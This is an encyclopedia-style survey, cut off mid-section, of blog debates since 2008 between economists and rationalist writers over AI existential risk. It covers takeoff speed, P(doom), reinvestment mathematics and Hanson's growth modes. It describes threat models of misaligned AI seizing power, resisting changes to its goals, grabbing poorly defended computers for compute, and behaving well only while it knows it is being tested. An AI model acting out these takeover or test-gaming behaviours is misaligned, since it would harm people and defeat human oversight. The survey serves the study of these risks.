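# Blog exchanges between economists and rationalist writers over AI existential risk

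## The writers, the blogs and the argument in outline

Since 2008 a few economists who blog have argued in public with a few writers from the rationalist community over whether advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. The economists are Robin Hanson, Tyler Cowen, Bryan Caplan and Noah Smith. The rationalist writers are Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. "Rationalist" here refers to a community that grew up around the sites Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, and whose members try to reason explicitly with probabilities. The argument took place mostly in blog posts, but it also included some spoken debate, several wagers and, in 2026, a quarrel about stock options.

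The exchanges are about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. None of the writers thinks AI is trivial. Even Caplan, one of the most sceptical, compares it to electricity and the internet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

### The writers and where they wrote

Hanson and Yudkowsky began as co-authors on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006 and covered overconfidence, wishful thinking and other biases, and how to correct for them. A few dozen people wrote for it, but these two wrote most of the posts, according to the blog's *About* page. Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University in Virginia. In a 2014 post at Overcoming Bias, he mentions an earlier nine years as an AI researcher. Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI theorist with no university post. He helped to found the Singularity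 Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its founding to July 2000.

Early in 2009, a few months after debating Hanson at length about how suddenly AI would advance, Yudkowsky left Overcoming Bias for a new sister site, LessWrong. He seeded it with his old posts and opened it to other writers. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias, mostly as a personal blog, with Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman as co-bloggers for a while from 2012. Shulman had already written guest posts for the 2008 debate, and Wiblin appeared again in August 2026, when Cowen rebutted his objections in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026).

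Alexander, a psychiatrist, started as a reader. He recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that he was one of thousands who watched the 2008 debate, a few months after he discovered the community. He became a regular on LessWrong, started Slate Star Codex in 2013 and replaced it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase. He publishes long weekly surveys of AI news there and often answers other people's posts almost paragraph by paragraph.

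Marginal Revolution is the oldest and most widely read of the economists' blogs. Cowen and his colleague Alex Tabarrok started it in August 2003, and it has had new posts every day since. Caplan guest-blogged there in 2004, moved to the group blog EconLog in 2005, and now writes Bet On It. Smith, who writes Noahpinion, is the only one of the four economists from outside George Mason. He taught finance at Stony Brook University in New York before turning to writing full time.

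### Why so many came from one department

The other three work at George Mason University, whose *Faculty Blogs* page lists their blogs side by side. Caplan, writing at Econlib (2011), counted 9 bloggers among the 28 tenure-line members of the university's economics department. A few months earlier, Rich (2010) had put the department's total at 12 in *The Wonderful World of Masonomics*, probably by also counting people off the tenure line.

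Caplan attributed these economists' blogging to their backgrounds. He and his colleagues had found economics through libertarian books and friends and through wide reading in philosophy and history. They wanted to be public intellectuals, and a professorship was the realistic way to get paid for it. Caplan rejected the popular explanation that they blogged because they could not get into good journals. Cowen blogged more than almost anyone there and also published the most conventional papers. In America's Future's *The Virginia School*, Arnold Kling, another EconLog writer, gave a reason similar to Caplan's, that the department was more philosophical than mathematical.

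These explanations come from insiders and are flattering. The department's policy probably mattered too. Don Boudreaux, its chair in the 2000s, said that he rewarded faculty for blogging, and Cowen recalled in George Mason University's *Library of Congress archives Mason economics blogs* (2019) that the university had backed the bloggers from the start, when blogging still seemed weird. One result was that professors who were free and inclined to argue with anybody considered a theory of AI catastrophe that had almost no academic standing in 2008.

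Both groups also habitually put numbers on their beliefs. Hanson had long promoted prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Caplan makes bets, and his inventory of them at Econlib (2016) lists wagers, mostly for $100, on subjects such as American unemployment and inflation. That record impressed Yudkowsky enough that he made a bet with Caplan on the end of the world, and Caplan (2017) published the terms. Betting appeals to people who worry about overconfidence because it forces them to word a vague prediction so that someone can later check it, and because the loser has to pay.

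### The main exchanges

In March 2023, Cowen published a blog post about AI and existential risk. Alexander objected, Smith broadly agreed, and Mowshowitz disagreed at great length. Cowen replied to Alexander but not, at that point, to Mowshowitz. The blog post *AI risks* (2023) lists all five pieces and appeared on 30 March, within days of the first. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had just published its open letter (the "pause letter") asking for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

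The latest round began in August 2026, when Cowen replied to the science writer Tom Chivers in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). Cowen told people who fear AI to buy put options, contracts that pay their holder if an asset falls below a set price before a set date. The policy writer Matthew Yglesias responded in September with *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026).

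| Date | Exchange | Where |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate how suddenly AI will advance | Overcoming Bias |
| June 2011 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the same question in person | Jane Street Capital, a trading firm |
| 2014 | Hanson responds to *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom | Overcoming Bias |
| January 2017 | Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on the end of the world | EconLog |
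| March 2023 | Cowen, Alexander, Smith and Mowshowitz argue over existential risk as the pause letter circulates | Their own blogs |
| 2024 | Smith and Yudkowsky write separately on whether people could still trade with far more capable AI | Noahpinion and LessWrong |
| August–September 2026 | Cowen, Chivers, Wiblin and Yglesias argue over put options | Marginal Revolution and elsewhere |

The 2008 posts are easiest to read in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, which reprints them with a transcript of the 2011 debate and a later technical report by Yudkowsky. Hanson and Yudkowsky use "foom" to mean a very fast advance in which one AI project improves itself until it outstrips the rest of the world.

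### The argument in five steps

In 2016 Caplan challenged people who fear one particular catastrophe, such as AI, to explain why it was more compelling than all the catastrophes they ignore. Yudkowsky replied with a numbered list of statements and asked Caplan which of them he denied (reprinted in Caplan 2016). The first was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve any compact goal, so a very capable AI need not have humane aims.

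A list of premises is the best introduction to the dispute, because critics then have to say where the reasoning fails. The most careful list comes from outside the blogs. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, with 2070 as the deadline. The five steps below condense that argument and omit the deadline.

1. Capability: developers will become able to build AI systems that beat the best humans at work that confers power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans using an accurate picture of the world. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, would more than meet this description.
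2. Incentives: these systems will be useful enough that companies and governments have strong reasons to build and deploy them.
3. Misalignment: alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. An aligned system of this power will be much harder to build than a misaligned one that looks good enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some misaligned systems will try to gain and keep power over people, because power helps with almost any objective.
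5. Loss of control: people will fail to stop them, and humanity will permanently lose its say over its own future, or die out.

The power-seeking step separates this worry from ordinary fears about dangerous technology. Carlsmith compares the risk with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up the way a capable planner with conflicting aims would. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises more briefly, adds the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

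In a cruder version that skips most of the steps, humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter, so anything much smarter than humans will control ours. Carlsmith calls the analogy suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in the design of humans, whereas people will shape many features of the AI they build. In the sample that *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed, pessimists used the longer version more often, with 12 speakers arguing from misaligned goals and 4 from the intelligence gap alone.

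Caplan disagrees with the first claim on the list. Writing at Econlib in 2013, he was surprised that Hanson would even grant that superintelligence was plausible. But doubting superintelligence doesn't refute the argument. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that millions of AIs with only human ability could be threat enough if they were in charge of weapons and much of the economy.

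Hanson is harder to place. He has always found it plausible that machines will eventually beat people at nearly every mental task, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Takeoff is not part of any of the five steps, and Carlsmith says the core argument does not need a sudden one. The speed of takeoff matters mainly to the last step, because people can see trouble coming and experiment on weaker systems first if takeoff is slow, but have little warning and perhaps a single chance if it is fast. So a reader could agree with everything Hanson said in 2008 and still accept the argument, though with a lower probability at the end.

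Rationalists call a point a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their conclusion. Whether superintelligence is possible looks like a crux for Caplan. Whether takeoff is sudden may be a crux for some people and only a matter of degree for others.

### What a P(doom) figure measures

Because each step is conditional on the earlier ones, the probability of the whole chain is a product:

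P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4)

The bar means "given". Putting every factor at 80% gives about 33%, while putting every factor at 50% gives about 3%, so a moderate disagreement at each step produces a tenfold difference in the answer.

Cappelen and colleagues reverse the calculation, starting from the ways humanity could survive. Humanity survives if any one of four barriers holds: the science proves too hard, the world bans the research, powerful AIs turn out to have goals that spare us, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each barrier has a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6%. Getting it below one in a thousand would require about 82% confidence in every barrier. The exercise is useful for sceptics because they have to explain what will save us as well as what is wrong with the pessimist's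 story. It can't settle the dispute by itself, because the probabilities are guesses in both versions of the calculation.

The final number, a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, is called P(doom). The term seems to come from a 2009 LessWrong comment, and it spread widely in 2023. Yudkowsky's figure is above 95%. Mowshowitz gave 70% in September 2025. Carlsmith began at about 5% and had moved above 10% by May 2022.

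These P(doom) figures shouldn't be ranked, because they don't all cover the same event over the same period. Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophes by 2070 that come through AI systems seeking power. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. They also exclude a world in which AIs hold political control but let people run their own lives, which Carlsmith would probably count as a catastrophe. Some figures are also conditional. The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving gave 50% in October 2026 on the assumption that someone builds superintelligence.

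Even one person's figures can vary with the outcome being estimated. In April 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in that time. Within a week a newspaper headline reported his estimate of the chance of "doom" as 50%.

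## The case for a sudden takeoff by one AI project

In his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky predicted that AI would at some point become far more capable within weeks or even hours, and that this would happen inside a single project. He thought the AI could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades, probably including machines that build things molecule by molecule. Most people who disagreed with him doubted the speed, but Hanson mainly doubted that it would happen inside a single project. These are separate claims, and Yudkowsky argued for them separately.

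### Optimisation with a fixed brain

Yudkowsky began from the idea of an optimisation process, which steers events towards outcomes that rank high on some scale and that chance would almost never produce. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for MIRI, Yudkowsky (2013) gave two examples. Deep Blue, the chess computer, steered the board towards positions it scored as wins while Garry Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. Natural selection produces DNA that copies itself far better than a random string would. Neither process has to be conscious. He then defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

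How fast an optimiser makes progress depends on how many good opportunities are within reach, what resources it has for searching, and how efficiently it uses those resources. That efficiency depends on the optimiser's own design, and Yudkowsky argued that human inventors have never been able to change theirs.

He explained this with a stack of levels. An engineer designs a bridge using knowledge, such as how gravity works. Earlier people acquired that knowledge with the help of science, which is knowledge about how to find things out. They did the science with neural circuitry that natural selection had built and that they could not inspect. The upper levels improve one another. For example, Yudkowsky described in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) how farming led to surpluses and cities, which supported specialists who could spend their lives on one subject. But no invention improved the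 neural circuitry, which has stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years.

The levels also improved at different rates. Under roughly constant pressure, natural selection improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate. Once brains were more or less fixed, they increased knowledge and technology exponentially or a little faster, because knowledge helps produce more knowledge. Yudkowsky inferred that progress should speed up again if its results could also improve the brain, or whatever replaced it.

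The inference fails if better minds become much harder to find as minds improve. Yudkowsky looked for signs of that in human evolution and found none. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Homo habilis*, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. This is some of the best evidence in the 2008 posts, but it assumes that selection pressure stayed constant. In *New report*, the post announcing the 2013 study, he allowed that selection pressures probably increased over hominid history. If so, returns could have diminished even though the rate of improvement stayed steady. Yudkowsky called the short version of his argument incredibly oversimplified, but he thought a fuller analysis led to about the same conclusion.

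### When the designer can redesign itself

Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary engineering problem, like writing a chess program. But if the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory, it can install the new one and tackle the next problem with a better memory. Its engineering work is then also redesigning its own mind. This is called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the process that makes it capable, so each gain helps produce the next.

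Many readers replied that humanity already does this through science and culture. Yudkowsky thought the two cases were different enough to treat separately. A person who learns calculus gains new knowledge, but the brain's underlying rules for learning stay the same.

Recursion doesn't guarantee an explosion. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, might optimise itself once, become 50% faster and have nothing left to gain. Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat, rewrote some of its own rules of thumb, used the better rules to find a few more, and stalled. Yudkowsky expected any young AI to stall like this if its programmers left it alone. They would have to keep improving it themselves until it could make improvements big enough to set off others. He expected the sharpest break when the AI became able to do AI research itself, but he didn't claim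 to know how little would be enough to start a foom. *New report* calls these minimal conditions the great open uncertainty.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) Yudkowsky added reasons for a jump that don't depend on recursion. One is a sudden gain in hardware. An AI on a thousand processors might be improving so slowly that its next set of changes would take fifty years. It might then take over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent a great many, and have 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement to the code would run on the larger system too. Another reason is that processors are much faster than neurons. Neurons fire a couple of hundred times a second at most, while an ordinary processor of the time ran at two billion cycles a second. A mind that ran a million times faster than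 a human one would get through a year of thought in about 31 seconds.

Yudkowsky offered these as alternatives, so refuting one does not refute the forecast. They share the assumption that more hardware helps only a program that already thinks in roughly the right way. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear Cyc, Lenat's huge database of common-sense facts, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

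### The arithmetic of reinvestment

The simplest version of the mathematics concerns a bond. If its owner spends the interest every year, the total return y grows in a straight line with time t, where m is the yearly payment:

y = m·t

If the owner reinvests the interest, the rate of growth depends on how much there is already. With m now standing for the interest rate, and a starting sum of 1:

dy/dt = m·y, so y = e^(m·t)

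Reinvesting the interest on a bond makes its total return grow exponentially instead of in a straight line. Yudkowsky used this example to show why a new feedback loop makes old trends a poor guide. He didn't think anyone could write down the true equation for a self-improving AI.

In 2013 he named the central unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If an AI spends its mental work on making itself better, how much extra mental work does it get back? Let each unit of improvement lead to k further units. One initial unit gives k units in the first round and k² in the second, and after n rounds the total is

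1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ = (1 − kⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − k), if k is not exactly 1.

| k | Total after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 11 | 51 | 101 |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | 1,281 | about 152,000 |
| 2 | 2,047 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

If k is below 1, the total levels off at 1/(1 − k). If k is exactly 1, the total grows in a straight line, and if k is above 1, each round is bigger than the one before. The difference between 0.9 and 1.1 might seem small to someone who watched only the first ten rounds.

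Diminishing returns mean k falls over time. If k starts at 2 and loses a tenth of its value every round, the rounds grow until the seventh, then shrink, and the total levels off at about 107 units. So even if returns diminish quickly, the AI can still gain a hundred times the original improvement. Whether that is alarming depends on where the AI started and what a unit is worth. Yudkowsky accepted that physics sets a ceiling, but thought this made no difference to his forecast if the ceiling was far above the human brain.

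With harsher diminishing returns, the process stops almost at once. Yudkowsky considered the case in which investing w units of work yields only log(w), since many search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance. With natural logarithms, 100 units yield 4.61. Adding that to the original 100 and reinvesting yields 4.65, and further rounds barely change the figure. Chess programs behave somewhat like this, since a fixed program needs exponentially more computing power for linear gains in strength, but human players seem to improve roughly in line with the time they spend studying. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to Kasparov having learned the regularities of chess while Deep Blue searched through its moves. An AI's returns might fall somewhere in between.

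Yudkowsky described a different future for each range of k. If k is below 1, even machines as good as the mathematician John von Neumann add little, because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries, and life goes on much as before. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy and people have some chance to react. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If k is well above 1, and the AI can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories, the result is a foom.

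His boldest claim about these curves was that a gentle takeoff is improbable. He argued that a process that folds back on itself should either peter out or explode, and that a gentle takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* objected that the bond equation gives a smooth curve for every value of m, with no line between slow and fast. The commenter was right, and other equations strengthen the objection. If growth is proportional to the square root of y, then y grows roughly as the square of time, which is neither a stall nor an explosion. Every power of y between 0 and 1 gives a similar result.

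Yudkowsky told a different commenter that AI progress could run at any of an enormous range of speeds, and that only a narrow band of them would match the human timescale. This version of the claim is easier to defend, but it assumes that human laboratories and factories won't set the pace. One reader replied that they would at first, because people would be doing all the early work.

### The nuclear chain reaction

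Yudkowsky took the letter k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of further fissions each fission causes. On 2 December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago had a pile of uranium and graphite 57 layers high. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. The team drew out the last control rod in stages, and each time the radiation rose and levelled off. After the final pull it kept rising, doubling every two minutes. Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes, enough time for 14 doublings, which would multiply the radiation by about 16,000. The radiation would have levelled off again if k had been 0.9994 instead of 1.0006.

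The story supports only the claim that a process of small, regular steps can change character when one number crosses a threshold, and that anyone who extrapolated from the earlier readings would have been wrong. It gives no reason to think that k is above 1 for AI. A reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* complained at the time that Hanson would not have disputed anything in it, and that Fermi, unlike Yudkowsky, had a model that made precise predictions. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact, and in 2013 he added that he intended no argument by analogy. One fission is much like another, but an AI has to find a new improvement each time, so its progress would be much less regular.

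The physics also has a complication that matters for AI. About 0.6% of the neutrons in such a pile come out late, from the decay of fission products. Fermi's reaction could not sustain itself without them, because k was only 0.9946 counting prompt neutrons alone, so their delay slowed the reaction's growth. If prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings would have taken less than a second and a half.

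So k determines whether growth continues, and the slowest essential step in the loop determines how fast. An AI that has to wait for new chips or long experiments is like Fermi's pile, which people could watch and switch off, while one that can gain a great deal just by rewriting its software is more like a bomb. Yudkowsky expected the second kind. He also pointed out that Fermi could proceed safely because he already understood neutrons and uranium, whereas nobody understood nearly as well how much an AI gains from better algorithms or more hardware.

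### From chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's other analogy, which compared humans with chimpanzees, was more important in the 2011 debate at Jane Street. By his figures, the two species share about 95% of their DNA and separated about five million years ago, which is too little time for evolution to build much complicated new machinery. Their brains have almost the same areas, though some are larger in humans. Yet chimpanzees do no science, and adding more of them would not change that, even though four chimpanzees have about as much brain volume as one human.

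If a modest change in design once made this much difference, a few last changes to an AI might too. A project slightly ahead of its rivals could then make those changes first, and its AI would become far more capable than theirs.

Yudkowsky recognised several weaknesses in the comparison. It is a single example, and programmers may face different obstacles from those in evolution. Five million years is also long enough for a long series of useful changes, each making the next possible, so there may have been no final missing part. In *Hard Takeoff* he therefore called the comparison "only a light suggestion" of a threshold. Hanson thought the decisive change was the ability to pass on culture, and doubted that many more changes like it remained to be found.

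The comparison has two further limits. No hominid ever redesigned its own brain, so the comparison is evidence for a threshold in ability but not evidence about recursive self-improvement. The rise of humans was also sudden only by the standards of evolution. Yudkowsky cared about relative speed. People built factories in a tiny fraction of the time natural selection needed to produce the machinery of the cell, and he expected AI to outpace people in a similar way. But we can't infer from that ratio whether a takeoff would take days or decades.

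### Why the gains would stay in one project

At Jane Street, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for his scenario, in which a small team adds some deep insights of its own to other people's published work and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. He guessed that the field needed about ten more major insights into intelligence, and probably fewer than a hundred.

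He expected the gains to stay within one project mainly because AI systems could not share what they had learned, so an AI would find it much easier to improve itself than to sell the improvement. He observed in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* that a programmer in 2008 could get a database of chess games but could not buy another program's understanding of chess. Because projects used different architectures, one system's concepts and code changes were useless in another. Even two copies of the same program that each saw an apple and learned about it separately would record what they had learned in different forms.

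Yudkowsky argued that even if AIs later learned to trade improvements, they would start too late to spread the gains. In his view, an AI that could understand another system's improvement and work out how to fit it into its own code could also do AI research, and by then it should already be able to set off a takeoff.

He also doubted that the world would fill up with specialised AIs that matched human abilities only as a group. He thought that doing biological research at a human level takes a whole mind, and that a system with such a mind could learn many other jobs. He compared an AI that could do only such research to an economy that could make only toasters. He argued that secrecy would also help keep gains within one project, because firms either publish their research or keep it to themselves. He knew of no group of firms that traded discoveries only among its members. He told the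 audience, to laughter, that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish.

Much of this described AI research in 2008, and Yudkowsky made his conclusion conditional on it. If the leading projects came to share an architecture or build on the same components, most of the argument for locality would no longer hold. Hanson expected AI to be an industry with common standards, like any other.

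But Yudkowsky also argued that humans would fall behind even if AIs traded improvements and all took off together. Nobody could install the improvements in a human brain, whose neurons would keep firing at the same rate. People in such an economy would be like a country that no one can invest in and that can't adopt new technology. Whether the takeoff was local would then determine which AIs ended up with power, but it might make little difference to humans.

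*Permitted Possibilities and Locality* also describes outcomes that should not happen if the theory is right, which makes the theory easier to test than most forecasts. An AI that has been rewriting itself should not improve from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Programmers also should not be able to push an AI smoothly to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then slightly beyond, without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought a smooth climb to average human ability was possible but unlikely, and said such a climb would count against him to some degree.

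### One chance to get it right

Yudkowsky wrote that whether a foom was good or bad would depend on the AI's goals. If one project pulled ahead of the rest of the world in weeks, nobody could overrule its AI afterwards, and that first system's goals would largely determine what happened to everyone.

He combined this with three other theses. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which he later put to Caplan. The second, "instrumental convergence", is the reasoning behind the power-seeking step, and also implies that most AIs would resist changes to their goals. Such an AI could harm people without any hostility towards them. The third, "complexity of value", holds that what people care about doesn't reduce to a simple rule, so an instruction such as "make humans happy" leaves most of it out. Yudkowsky's example was a proposal to train an AI to value happiness with pictures of smiling people.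 He thought a powerful enough AI trained this way would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces.

People usually make dangerous technology safe by trial and error. A boiler explodes, engineers find out why, and they build a better one. This works because each accident is small compared with the society that learns from it, and because there is time to learn before the next one. Neither condition holds in a foom. The AI's mistakes while it is weak are harmless and may reveal little about how it will behave when it is strong, and people may not get a chance to recover from its first serious mistake after that. Yudkowsky compared this to plutonium that has gone prompt critical, which can deliver a fatal dose of radiation before anyone has time to take a breath.

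Researchers therefore had to solve alignment before the takeoff began. Yudkowsky thought the only way to do this was to understand intelligence well enough to build an AI that could prove each change to its own code was correct, or at least not catastrophic. The researchers' insight would speed up the work, but the AI would have to forgo any improvement it could not yet verify. A team with only partial insight would not be held back in this way. Its AI might start out less intelligent than its makers but much faster, and improve itself until it understood its own workings. Yudkowsky called this the major nightmare scenario. If the first project to reach takeoff settles the outcome, careful researchers have to get there before careless ones, even though they have more to do.

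## The case for gradual growth shared across the economy

In *AI Risk, Again*, a 2023 post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes at length, Hanson predicted that some time in the next few centuries the world economy would probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, most likely caused by AI. The economy now doubles about every fifteen years. After the transition, it might double every few months or faster, and another jump might follow within a year or two.

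Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about locality, the extent to which the gains from a takeoff stay inside one project instead of spreading through the economy. Hanson thought nearly all of the gains would spread.

### Growth modes

The forecast comes from a paper on economic history, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998). Hanson started with estimates of total world output that the economist Brad De Long had worked out from population figures, since output per person hardly changed for most of history. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones based on genetics, which suggest that about ten thousand people were alive two million years ago. This gave him 54 data points.

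He then looked for a curve that fitted them. In his work, a growth mode is a long era in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. His preferred model has three modes: hunting, farming and industry. For comparison, he added an earlier era in which the largest animal brains grew at a steady rate.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
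| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting (foraging) | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 152 times faster |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 246 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 144 times faster |

The last row looks wrong, because the world economy has never doubled every 6.3 years and industry did not begin in 2020. The explanation is in how Hanson joined the modes together. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is

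(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The economy switches abruptly to whichever mode is bigger when *a* is large, and blends the two over a long period when *a* is close to zero. The best fit for farming was 2.4, a sharp switch, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The best fit for industry was 0.094. Hanson suggested that industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. On this reading, the world is still partway through the industrial transition, and the fifteen-year doubling time is a mixture of the old and new rates.

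On the changeover date, the model's growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5% a year, which doubles output every twelve or thirteen years. World output actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). So the economy has been growing more slowly than Hanson's preferred curve implied, and the 6.3-year figure is the least reliable of his doubling times.

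### What the pattern implies for a next mode

Suppose that a fourth mode arrives and that it is faster than industry by one of the three factors in the table.

- 6.3 years ÷ 246 ≈ 9 days
- 6.3 years ÷ 152 ≈ 15 days
- 6.3 years ÷ 144 ≈ 16 days

Hanson gave these doubling times as 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be about 67 million times larger after a year if nothing stopped it. If the calculation starts from the observed doubling time of fifteen years instead of 6.3, the results are between 22 and 38 days, which are almost as strange.

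The three answers agree closely, but they rest on only three ratios, one of which compares human output with the size of animal brains. Hanson's other model adds four exponential curves. It fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and gives possible doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The same history therefore supports doubling times from under three weeks to four years. Hanson wrote in the abstract of a later version of the paper that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century.

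Hanson trusted the dates even less. World output grew about 480-fold under hunting and about 190-fold under farming. By 2000 it had already grown by more than either under industry, so on that measure the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gave 2067 or 2075. When Hanson refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, the doubling time for industry barely changed, at 6.4 years, but the changeover date moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that the model was better at estimating growth rates than timing.

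Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a rival model to similar data. It has no separate modes. Growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets bigger:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. Roodman's best estimate for B is 0.55. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by about 46%, so each doubling takes roughly two-thirds as long as the last, and output in the model reaches infinity on a finite date. His median date is 2047, though he does not expect infinite output in reality. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it may either grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

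It is hard to tell from the data whether growth sped up in steps or along a smooth curve. A participant in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had written a paper full of growth equations, admitted that the figures are so bad that elaborate mathematics may tell us no more than verbal debate. But the answer matters for safety. In *The Growth Groove Game*, Hanson observed that past transitions between growth modes took less time than the economy needed to double under the old mode and more than it needed under the new one. For an economy that doubles every fifteen years, this rule gives a transition of about a decade. He thought that was plenty of time for companies to discover alignment problems through ordinary testing, though the estimate rests on only two or three past transitions.

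*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes the more basic objection that nobody has stated when this kind of extrapolation applies. Suppose someone asks whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill all of humanity. Replying that economic transitions have always taken longer than a few minutes would not answer the question. We have to work out what the bomb would do before we can tell whether the economic trend is relevant. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered no other basis for estimating how fast things would go, and appealed only to uncertainty.

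A trend is better than nothing when we don't know the mechanism, but Hanson's trend is in world output, and he and Yudkowsky disagree about who would get that output. Even if the economy began to double every two weeks, the growth could all go to one firm or be shared among a million, so Hanson needed a separate argument about how it would be distributed.

### The company that would take over the world

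Hanson and Yudkowsky began their 2008 debate with an imaginary start-up called UberTool, which has found tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them over many rounds, selling little and sharing nothing until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as venture capitalists, that this plan had even a tiny chance. Bursts of mutual improvement do happen, he wrote, but they usually run out quickly, and no more than three in history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

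His example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He then led a skilled team that did this for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with hypertext, email and video conferencing. If any team was going to get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, it should have been this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. The tools didn't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at making tools.

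Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed some key insight. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the important factor was how directly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round, and that this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he couldn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. In terms of Yudkowsky's later reinvestment model, Engelbart's k was well below 1. Engelbart's case is evidence about people who improve their software while their brains stay the same, but much weaker evidence about software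 that does the research itself.

### What makes winners win by more

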